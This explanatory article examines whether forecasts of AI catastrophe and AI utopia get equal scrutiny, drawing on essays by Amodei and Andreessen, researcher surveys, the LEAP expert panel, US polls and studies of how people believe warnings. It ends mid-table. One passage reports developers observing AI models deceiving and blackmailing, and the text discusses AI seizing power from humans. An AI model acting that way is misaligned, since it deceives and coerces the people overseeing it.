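# Why forecasts of AI catastrophe and AI utopia get different scrutiny from the same people

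## What is being compared and what equal scrutiny would mean

A catastrophic forecast is a prediction that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A utopian forecast is a prediction that advanced AI will bring very large, lasting gains, such as the end of most disease or economic growth several times faster than today's. Scrutiny is how much evidence a person demands before accepting a forecast, how good that evidence must be, and how hard the person looks for flaws in the forecast. A person can scrutinize either kind of forecast far more than the other.

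Two forecasts from people at the AI developer Anthropic show the range. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He expected this progress to eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan.

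Suppose someone reads both forecasts on the same evening. She questions the extinction forecast, asking how a computer program would get hold of a weapon, why nobody would switch it off, and where the 10% comes from. Her only comment on the cancer forecast is that science has always surprised people. Her questions about extinction are good, but she doesn't ask equally good ones about the cures, such as who would run the clinical trials and where the figure of 5 to 10 years comes from. A reader of the opposite temperament would ask about the trials and accept the 10% without question.

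The forecasts also differ in form. Hubinger stated a probability, while Amodei assumed that very capable AI arrives and described the following years "if everything goes right", without giving a probability. Comparing them fairly requires putting them into the same form first.

### Probability, stakes and decisions

For an event that can happen only once, a probability is a degree of belief: how strongly a person expects the event, on a scale from 0 to 1. Betting gives the number a meaning. Someone who would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it snows tomorrow believes in snow to a degree of 10%. (The device breaks down for human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect.)

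Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the things to which a well-calibrated person gives 10%, about one in ten happens. No single forecast can show good or bad calibration; it takes a batch. For scoring forecasts one at a time, researchers often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain:

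If it rains: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
If it stays dry: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, answering 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score separates forecasters slowly when events are rare. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.01, a tiny difference. The gap is much larger if the event does happen, when they score 0.98 and 0.81. This is one reason years without a catastrophe do little to settle whether 1% or 10% was the better estimate.

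An outcome's stakes are how much better or worse the world would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. A household that thinks a fire is very unlikely still buys insurance because the loss would be ruinous, so buying insurance doesn't show that the household expects a fire. The weight an outcome deserves in a decision depends on its probability, its stakes, the drawbacks of the available actions, and whether those actions would change anything.

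Amodei keeps these apart when explaining why Anthropic talks more about risks than benefits. He argues that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change how likely the harms are. That is a reason to give catastrophe more attention, but it does not make catastrophe more probable. The same distinction applies to hopeful forecasts. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and likened deaths that AI would have prevented to murder. If AI is going to produce cures, delaying it would lead to deaths, but the number of lives at stake does not make the cures more likely.

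A person may also require stronger evidence to act on a risk than to believe in it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 companion essay on the dangers, Amodei takes the risks seriously but wants stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before governments go beyond limited rules, because regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. A critic would be wrong to read this as doubt about the danger.

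### The premise that both forecasts share

Most forecasts of either kind assume transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Amodei's essay on dangers repeats the definition of "powerful AI" from his essay on benefits, so the cancer cures and the threat would come from the same technology. That definition describes a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

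Write T for the arrival of transformative AI, "good" for the utopian outcome and "bad" for the catastrophic one. If neither outcome can happen without T, then:

P(good) = P(T) × P(good given T)
P(bad) = P(T) × P(bad given T)

The last term on each line is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens. Splitting the forecasts this way shows commitments that aren't visible in the headline numbers.

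Someone who gives 60% to the utopian outcome and 1% to the catastrophic one must put P(T) at 60% or more, because the utopian outcome requires T. Dividing the second line by P(T) gives P(bad given T) = P(bad) / P(T), which is at most 1% / 60%, or about 1.7%. If this person is certain of T, the figure falls to 1%. Either way, they believe there is less than a 2% chance that machines able to remake medicine and the economy would end in catastrophe.

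That may be correct, but it is a strong claim and needs its own reason. The reason has to hold in a world where T has happened. Perhaps AI systems will have no aims of their own, or defences will keep pace with attacks. "AI will never be that powerful" cannot be the reason, because the 60% is already based on AI having that much power.

Someone who is 90% sure of catastrophe might laugh at the idea of AI curing diseases because they think AI is too weak to do real biology. Being 90% sure of catastrophe means being at least 90% sure of T. This person can still consistently give the utopian outcome a low probability, and if the two outcomes exclude each other, they can give it at most 10%. But their reason is inconsistent with their forecast, because an AI that can defeat every government on Earth is not too weak for cell biology. They could consistently argue instead that such an AI would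 not be working for us, or that nobody would be alive to be cured.

The formula is an approximation that can fail for both catastrophe and cures. Catastrophe may require less capability than cures do. Amodei's list of things that slow progress includes experiments on living cells, which can't be rushed, and legal requirements for clinical trials. Someone spreading a pathogen doesn't need to wait for a trial. Large medical gains could also build up over decades from ordinary AI tools, without T. If a person expects half of that 60% to come from ordinary tools, their P(T) only has to be at least 30%, and the ceiling on P(bad given T) doubles to 3.3%. They still need to explain the low figure.

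### What counts as unequal scrutiny

Scrutiny is unequal when a person holds two equally supported claims to different standards. Giving two claims different probabilities does not by itself prove unequal scrutiny. The standard rule for learning from evidence is to multiply the odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a person starts at 50% for one forecast and 1% for another, then sees evidence for each that is three times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. The first probability rises to 75% and the second to about 3%. The two probabilities end up 72 points apart even though the person treated both pieces of evidence the same way.

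Any bias must lie in the multiplying or in the starting figures. The multiplying is biased when a person discounts evidence for one forecast but gives full credit to evidence of the same quality for the other. Starting figures usually come from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened before. The base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases a person chooses to count. Someone who classes AI cures as "new medicines" and AI catastrophe as "failed prophecies of doom" has largely decided how likely each is before looking at any evidence about AI. Both classes may be defensible, but the person should be able to defend them by the same rule.

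It is hard to tell whether claims as different as a cure for cancer and extinction have equal support. Unequal scrutiny is easier to see in their shared premise, T, because it is the same claim in both forecasts. Someone who demands proof that AI will become so capable when discussing extinction, but assumes it when discussing cancer, is applying two standards to one claim. The evidence for T is the same in both cases, so it cannot justify the difference.

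Whether two forecasts get unequal scrutiny depends on the reasons given for each verdict, and the verdicts alone reveal less. In the summary line of *The death of humanity*, a commentary in *Fortune*, Messer (2026) writes that the death in the title "is not coming", that everyone telling that story is selling something, and that "the most magical age in human history" is on its way. Messer firmly rejects one forecast and firmly accepts the other. The remark about selling is no help in comparing them unless it also applies to people who promote the magical age.

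### Who holds which position

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) appears to apply a stricter standard of testability to forecasts of catastrophe than to forecasts of benefit. Andreessen predicts dramatically faster productivity growth and says that AI will let people take on challenges "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel", on the grounds that human intelligence improves almost every outcome in life and more intelligence should improve them further. Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is code that people own and control, and it is not alive and so has no goals. Andreessen also asks people who issue such warnings what their testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it, but does not ask this about the promise of curing all diseases, which comes with no date and no result that would count against it.

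Andreessen's position can be partly defended. "It has no goals" is the kind of reason needed to support the 1.7%, since it would apply however capable AI became and would lower P(bad given T) without changing P(good given T). He also grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes. But the reason may not be good enough. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, points out that Andreessen describes AI tutors as infinitely patient and compassionate when discussing benefits, but treats AI as mere code when discussing danger. If a system can behave patiently without wanting anything, it can presumably behave destructively that way too. Jacobs also objects to the reference class. Andreessen takes his history of warnings from the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics about technology, and Jacobs asks where in it one would find the people who warned of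 bad outcomes and were right.

The gains Andreessen predicts in his manifesto are large enough to meet the definition of a utopian forecast. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and foresees a human population of 50 billion or more. He would dispute the label, since he also writes "we are not Utopians". He lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" that he says has lasted six decades.

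Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect catastrophe by default. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their thesis, where "it" is an AI that surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. This is a conditional forecast with a probability close to 1, and it leaves open how likely anyone is to build such an AI. The forecast doesn't rely on doubts about what AI could do, so Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the inconsistency of someone who fears AI but thinks it too weak for biology. They still have to defend a conditional probability near 100% as thoroughly as Andreessen has to defend one below 2%.

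In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that most people underestimate both how radical the upside of AI could be and how bad the risks could be. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejects both the view that AI systems cannot seize power and the view that they must. As evidence against the first view, he cites deception, blackmail and other behaviour that developers have already observed in their models. He replies to the second that a vague conceptual argument about incentives is not proof, and that clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out wrong.

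That last remark could also apply to Amodei's own forecast for biology, which rests on a conceptual argument about how much faster discoveries would come if researchers were smarter. But Amodei calls the forecast a guess and expects its details to be wrong, so the two essays may share the same standard of distrusting certainty.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that utopian and dystopian visions share a mistaken premise, that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They accept that AI may transform society, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Their doubt is largely about speed. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a Harvard talk by Narayanan, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), summarises the argument: AI methods, the applications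 people build on them, and the adoption of those applications are separate stages, and even transformative effects will unfold slowly. Fast progress in models therefore does not refute the position, though it makes it depend more on the claim that adoption lags. In the formula, someone who doubts a sudden T lowers both probabilities by the same factor, so reaching two low numbers in this way involves no double standard.

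A few critics dismiss both forecasts for reasons other than how likely they are. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. Her argument about attention could hold even if both forecasts had a fair chance of coming true. Technology critic Paris Marx, quoted by Wennerberg, calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes companies' products sound more capable than they are. This objection concerns motives, which can justify closer scrutiny of a claim but cannot show that it is false.

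## What people forecast when asked about both outcomes

People who argue in public for one extreme forecast rarely have to give a probability for the other, but survey researchers can ask them for both. The answers show how many people expect one extreme while ruling out the other, though they don't measure scrutiny directly.

### AI researchers on flourishing and extinction

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (such as fast-growing human flourishing), mildly good, neutral,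 mildly bad, and extremely bad (such as human extinction). In terms of the earlier formula, respondents were estimating P(good given T) and P(bad given T).

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these net optimists gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of net pessimists gave the extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Among all respondents, 64% gave both extremes some chance. The median probability was 5% for the extremely bad outcome and 10% for the extremely good one.

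Net optimists were still less likely than other researchers to give an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. They made up 68% of the sample, and 48% of them gave it at least 5%. Across the whole sample the figure was 58%, so roughly four in five of the remaining researchers must have done so.

The 59% and 48% figures don't show that pessimists are more open-minded than optimists. The good end of the scale, rapid growth in flourishing, is much less extreme than human extinction, and researchers as a whole thought it twice as likely. Someone applying the same standard to both would therefore more readily give the good outcome at least a 5% chance. The 52% of net optimists who gave extinction or similarly bad outcomes less than 5% may also have good reasons to think such powerful machines are safe.

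Grace and colleagues also found that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes gave high probabilities to good ones. The format of the question makes this surprising. When five numbers have to add up to 100%, raising one leaves less for the other four, so high hopes should tend to go with low fears. Two invented respondents show how both can be high:

| | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
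|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 30% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Respondent B | 2% | 50% | 30% | 16% | 2% |

A and B both think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, giving them 50% and 52%. They disagree about how much AI would change. A expects an upheaval but is unsure whether it will be good or bad, while B expects effects of an ordinary size. A therefore puts more probability on the extremes and less on the middle of the scale than B does.

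A may also have no firm view and be spreading the percentages out of ignorance. Either way, A is not accepting one extreme with little scrutiny while dismissing the other. The 36% of researchers who gave zero to at least one extreme are more likely to be doing that. Taken literally, a probability of zero can't be changed by evidence, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero. But some of those researchers probably rounded a small number down to zero.

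### How far wording moves the answer

Grace and colleagues also asked each researcher one of three questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of those asked whether future AI advances would cause it, 47% gave at least a 10% chance. The share was 41% when the question added "within the next 100 years" and 51% when it named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The five-outcome question produced the lowest figure, 38%.

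The 51% is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Chance could explain the four-point gap, since separate groups of 1,321 and 661 people answered the two questions, but the narrower question should still have drawn lower answers. The median is also sensitive to small differences because many people answer in round numbers. The share answering at least 10% was 47% on one question and 51% on the other, which put the medians at 5% and 10%.

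The surveyed researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, from deepfakes to engineered viruses, but they did not rate hopeful scenarios or answer three versions of a question about flourishing. If naming a cause makes extinction seem more likely, naming a cure might make utopia seem more likely too, but this survey can't show whether it does.

Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the researchers to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent." So over half attributed the concerns largely to misunderstandings, while the median forecast in their field for extinction or something like it is 5%. The two views are consistent, because a person can worry about a real risk for bad reasons. But nobody asked the researchers whether hopes for AI also rest on misunderstandings,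 so we can't tell whether they judge hopes more gently.

Only 15% of the researchers the team contacted took part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 5% median did not come from worried people volunteering more often. She points out that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median. The last point is the most persuasive, since people who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to join a survey because of it.

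Perhaps people who write 5% mean something far smaller. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), whose respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about any small probability, including the 10% for extreme flourishing.

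Researchers have become less hopeful about AI since 2016, but not more fearful. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, even though the researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier.

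Grace's team ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts still listed the results as "coming soon" in a text written after the journal version of the 2023 survey came out in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 39% said faster progress would. Researchers may have become more worried since then, but the two questions differ, and neither is about what researchers expect to happen.

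### One panel on harms and benefits

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry and policy specialists, economists, superforecasters and members of the US public. Superforecasters are people who have been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments on short-term questions. In the summer of 2026, the panel forecast harms in one round and benefits in the next.

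In both rounds the organisers asked for conditional forecasts, one assuming that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one assuming that it progresses rapidly. Slow progress means that AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. This helps in comparing hopes with fears, because forecasters can't assume that AI is very capable in one round but not in the other.

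*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines a catastrophe as AI directly killing over a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of this at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow until 2030, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. The 2% includes the risk from AI that might become transformative between 2030 and 2100.

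The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports experts' median forecasts of AI's benefits. The median expert expects US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Advanced economies, which have recently grown about 2% a year, are forecast to grow 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Experts do not expect people to rate their lives much higher as a result. The average rating worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and the median forecasts for 2040 are mostly between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advances.

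| What the experts forecast | Form of the answer | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | Chance | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | Amount | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | Amount | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | Amount | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

The organisers asked about the gravest harms as chances of an extreme event, and about benefits mostly as amounts. A median forecast of an amount is the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. If they had asked for a median forecast of how many people an AI catastrophe will kill by 2100, an expert who gives catastrophe a 10% chance would have to answer zero, and the results would not show the danger. A median can hide an extreme benefit in the same way. A median lifespan forecast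 of 95 years is compatible with either a 5% chance of reaching 150 or no chance.

There is enough information on growth to make a rough comparison with catastrophe. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will grow by at least 10% in 2050, five times the recent rate. Growth that fast would be utopian if it lasted. The chance of catastrophe by the same year is 5%. The growth figure covers a single year and the catastrophe figure covers 24 years, so their ratio means little. But these experts clearly consider both extremes possible.

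Their median forecasts are still far from what the enthusiasts expect. A life expectancy of 95 is a gain of a fifth, whereas Amodei foresaw a doubling of the human lifespan. The forecasts also vary widely around the median. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the panel's first rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between people.

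### What forecasters objected to

Panel members also wrote their reasons, which are more direct evidence of scrutiny than any probability. The scenario specified how capable AI would be, so they had to look for reasons that capability might not lead to the outcome.

Some members doubted that a catastrophe would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective rules in time. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether the remaining time would be enough.

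On the benefits, many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would soon do much to cut deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep those deaths high. Many expected longer lives to go mainly to people with higher incomes. Some thought AI could close off the usual way poor countries become richer, because robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries. They also argued against expecting a rise in life satisfaction, because neither the 2008 financial crisis nor COVID-19 had moved the global average much.

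Critics of the catastrophic forecast therefore expect institutions to notice a danger and act, while critics of the hopeful forecasts doubt that institutions will deliver what science makes possible. A forecaster who held both views would need to explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that a rich country's government can restrict an AI system within days of a disaster, while a poor country may need decades to build clinics. But protection from AI may also require many governments to act at once, which they have often been slow to do. Some panel members raised similar doubts in the same round, arguing that governments usually regulate how people use a product and seldom block its release.

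Past trends also gave forecasters more reason to doubt the good outcome than the bad one. They could cite the flat trend in life satisfaction as a reason to doubt that people's lives would become happier. There is no comparable trend for AI catastrophes, and the absence of any so far is only weak evidence against them.

This evidence doesn't prove that panel members judged one outcome more harshly than the other. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises their reasons with words such as "some", without counts, and the people who trusted institutions in June may not be those who doubted them in July. Matching each person's comments across the two rounds would show whether the same people did both. The objections to benefits are more concrete, but that may be because life expectancy and tuberculosis deaths are more familiar subjects than the death of a tenth of humanity.

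### Why the public is gloomier but expects fewer disasters

In an earlier round, from April and May 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with only 42% of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

Superforecasters were the most hopeful group about AI overall, but they also gave the highest probability that it would do serious harm. The organisers asked how likely it was that, before the end of 2050, there would be an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public put the chance at 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

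The most likely explanation is that the public expects less of AI. In the April and May round, panel members rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. The average rating was about 8.1 for experts, 7.9 for superforecasters and 7.3 for the public. The public expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks in 2037, experts in 2030 and superforecasters in 2028. People who expect AI to be weaker have reason to expect both fewer disasters and fewer cures from it. Respondents A and B differed in the same way.

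The harm event is also a low bar that is compatible with a good result overall. Motor vehicles kill far more than 50 people every year, and most people would not want to be without them. A small yearly risk is enough to clear the bar by 2050. If the risk is the same each year, a 62% chance over the 24 and a half years from mid-2026 requires only 3.9% a year:

1 − (1 − 0.039)^24.5 ≈ 0.62

The public's 35% estimate corresponds to about 1.7% a year. A person who thinks about a single year and forgets that the probability accumulates over time will give too low an estimate.

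Finally, much of the harm the public expects from AI would not be an event with a date or a death toll. About two-thirds of the public group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 39% expected it to make them worse at difficult decisions. A person can therefore be pessimistic about AI without believing any catastrophic forecast, so it would be wrong to count the 58% who did not expect a positive effect as people who fear catastrophe.

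### How much depends on who is asked

Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation afterwards. Of about 180 people present, 89 filled in the survey both before and after.

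Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was about 50%. The median among AI researchers, for almost the same question, was 5%. Much of this tenfold gap must come from who chooses to attend a talk about a book with that title. The wording also differed, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which excludes the protective rules that some LEAP forecasters were counting on. They also offered a choice of seven probability ranges, and more than two years of fast AI progress separated the surveys.

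Another question in the study allows a cleaner comparison because other pollsters had used its exact wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the earlier polls, 70% of US voters agreed in 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

After the event, the audience's median estimate rose to about 70%. That overstates the change, since the median jumped from one range to the next while 61% of people kept their answer. The average rose by about six points. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. The newcomers may have learned something, or may have had no objections ready. Kestin and Soares did not ask about benefits, so we can't tell whether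 a talk by an enthusiast would have moved the same newcomers as far in the other direction.

### National polls

National pollsters avoid self-selected audiences, but they rarely ask for probabilities. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys from 2026, excluding polls that anyone can sign up for, which can be badly biased. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depended on the answers offered. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. In surveys with a middle answer, many people chose it, and only 9% of respondents in each of the Gallup and Pew surveys chose the positive answer.

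The difference was widest at the ends of the scale. In an Ipsos survey, 17% of respondents called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were more optimistic, giving a median probability of 10% to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one. The two results are not directly comparable, however, because the researchers assigned probabilities to several long-run outcomes, while each Ipsos respondent gave a single judgment.

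Americans have become more negative about AI in daily life. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 37% were more concerned than excited about it in 2021, and 18% were more excited than concerned. By 2026 the figures were 52% and 9%. Almost all of the rise in concern happened between 2022 and 2023, and the concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then.

National samples are also gloomier than LEAP's public group. Only 17% of Americans expect a positive effect over ten years, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, while 42% of LEAP's public group expected one over 20 years. The different periods may explain part of the gap. LEAP's public group also consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier studies, whose answers the organisers reweight to match the population. The puzzling combination of gloom and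 low expectations of disaster may therefore look different among Americans at large.

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but a person may be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction, and rightly so given the stakes. The 73% therefore cannot be compared with the researchers' 5% or the Harvard audience's 50%. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% want AI to develop more slowly than it has, or at least consider its pace too fast, and that figure cannot be compared with them either.

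Pollsters who asked about benefits separately found both hope and worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, concerned about jobs, and wanted to slow its development without stopping it. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a similar mixture. Someone who expects AI to cure a relative and take a neighbour's job can report both beliefs in such a poll. If asked only whether they are more concerned or more excited, the same person has to weigh one against the other, and an answer of "more concerned" leaves out the hope for a cure.

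## Why warnings are believed more easily than promises

In psychology experiments, people have been more inclined to believe a fact when it was presented as a warning than as good news. They have also tended to judge an outcome more likely when it would be worse, even when everyone was shown the same odds. Both effects are small and appear only under some conditions. Polls can't show whether people accept warnings about AI on weaker evidence than promises, because the evidence for the two differs, whereas these experiments keep the facts or the odds the same.

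### The same fact as a hazard and as a benefit

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, worded each of ten facts in two ways, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. An invented example of such a pair is "3% of people who take up this sport suffer a serious injury" and "97% of people who take up this sport enjoy it without serious injury." Each American volunteer in the online study saw one version of each fact, mixed in with six decoy statements, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely each statement was to be true.

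The 202 participants rated statements about hazards as more believable than statements about benefits, with averages of 4.74 and 4.34. The gap was medium-sized relative to the spread of ratings (d = 0.55), and it remained when any single statement was removed. Fessler and colleagues call this greater readiness to believe information about hazards "negatively biased credulity."

They compared the two versions only with each other, so we can't tell whether people trusted the warnings too much or the good news too little. Good news about a product or an activity often comes from someone selling it, so a little suspicion may be sensible. Fessler and colleagues also point out that equivalent statements can carry different messages. A speaker who mentions the 3% is warning the listener, while one who mentions the 97% is recommending the sport, so a listener who responds to them differently isn't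 necessarily making an arithmetic mistake.

In a second study with 977 participants, belief averaged 4.59 for hazard statements and 4.16 for benefit statements. This time the team also asked how dangerous people thought the world was. Those who thought it more dangerous believed the hazard statements more, but not the benefit statements. The link was weak, since a one standard deviation difference in perceived danger went with less than a tenth of a standard deviation in belief. The causation could also run the other way, because people who readily believe warnings will come to believe in many dangers.

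The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig had already found a similar tendency in German internet, university and community samples. Fessler's team did not know of that work when they ran their own studies, so the agreement is stronger evidence than a planned replication would be. Hilbig's explanation is that people process negative statements more fluently and take that ease as a sign of truth.

A later study with different materials had mixed results. Fessler, Pisor and Holbrook (2017), in *Political Orientation Predicts Credulity Regarding Putative Hazards*, used 16 statements, of which 14 were false. One was that eating carrots significantly improves vision, and another was that kale contains the toxic metal thallium. The team multiplied each person's belief in a statement by how large that person thought the hazard or benefit was. Among 472 participants, hazards scored 12.28 and benefits 11.96,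 a gap that chance could easily produce. In a second sample of 476, the scores were 12.82 and 11.48, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The team attributes the first result to having so few statements. Another problem is that people who think the hazards are larger get higher hazard scores even if they don't believe in them any more strongly.

In both samples, more conservative participants were more inclined to believe claims about hazards over claims about benefits. Their views on social issues, rather than on taxes and spending, accounted for this. But the statistical model, which also included age, sex and education, explained only about 1% of the variation in the first sample and 3% in the second. In the second sample, dropping one statement about terrorism left the link too weak to rule out chance. Fessler and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and the effect is far too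 small to predict which voters will believe a warning about AI.

### The poisoned orchard

The severity effect is the finding that people judge a bad outcome more likely when it would be worse, even when its true probability is the same. It is hard to study with real events because the worst ones also tend to be rare. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, therefore showed participants the true probability.

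Each participant saw three grids of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count. Each cell stood for an apple tree, and yellow cells were trees with bad apples. Yellow cells made up under 5% of one grid, about half of another and over 90% of the third. Some participants read that a bad apple was fatally poisonous, and others that it tasted sour. For each grid, they all estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter, picking at random, would take a bad apple.

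People gave higher estimates when the apples could kill. The team found the same thing in an exact repeat and in a third study with new colours and proportions. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 5 percentage points in the first study and about 3 in each of the other two.

*Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009), a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, also describes two in which severity made no difference. A bomber short of fuel had to drop its bomb somewhere inside a circle on a map. The bomb would either land harmlessly in a river or explode on land, which was a crowded city in one version and empty fields in the other. Participants thought a hit on the land equally likely in both versions, even though it would kill everyone in the city.

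Harris's explanation is that nobody in the bomber story has a decision left to make, whereas the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard. An estimate that is too low does harm only if somebody might act on it. To test this, Harris told all participants that the apples were deadly and varied what the farmer could do. Some read that he had no options left, while others read that he was considering an electric fence, which might itself hurt the girl, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The second group gave higher estimates, except for the grid that was almost entirely yellow. Because the apples were deadly in both versions, fear of the outcome cannot fully explain the higher estimates.

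A further experiment, about debris falling from training flights, supported the same conclusion but gave weaker evidence than the fence experiment. Severity raised the estimates when the air force was still choosing a site, but not when only one site was available. However, the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant.

Harris then ran four studies of good outcomes. In one, an employee drew a box that might hold a watch worth £9,820 in one version or a paperweight worth £9.99 in the other. In two more, scientists searched a rainforest site for a plant that could cure either cancer or cold sores. In the last, 100 psychology students estimated their chance of drawing a black straw, and half of them would win a Mars bar if they did.

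| Story | Extreme outcome | Mild outcome | Decision still open? | Extreme outcome judged likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
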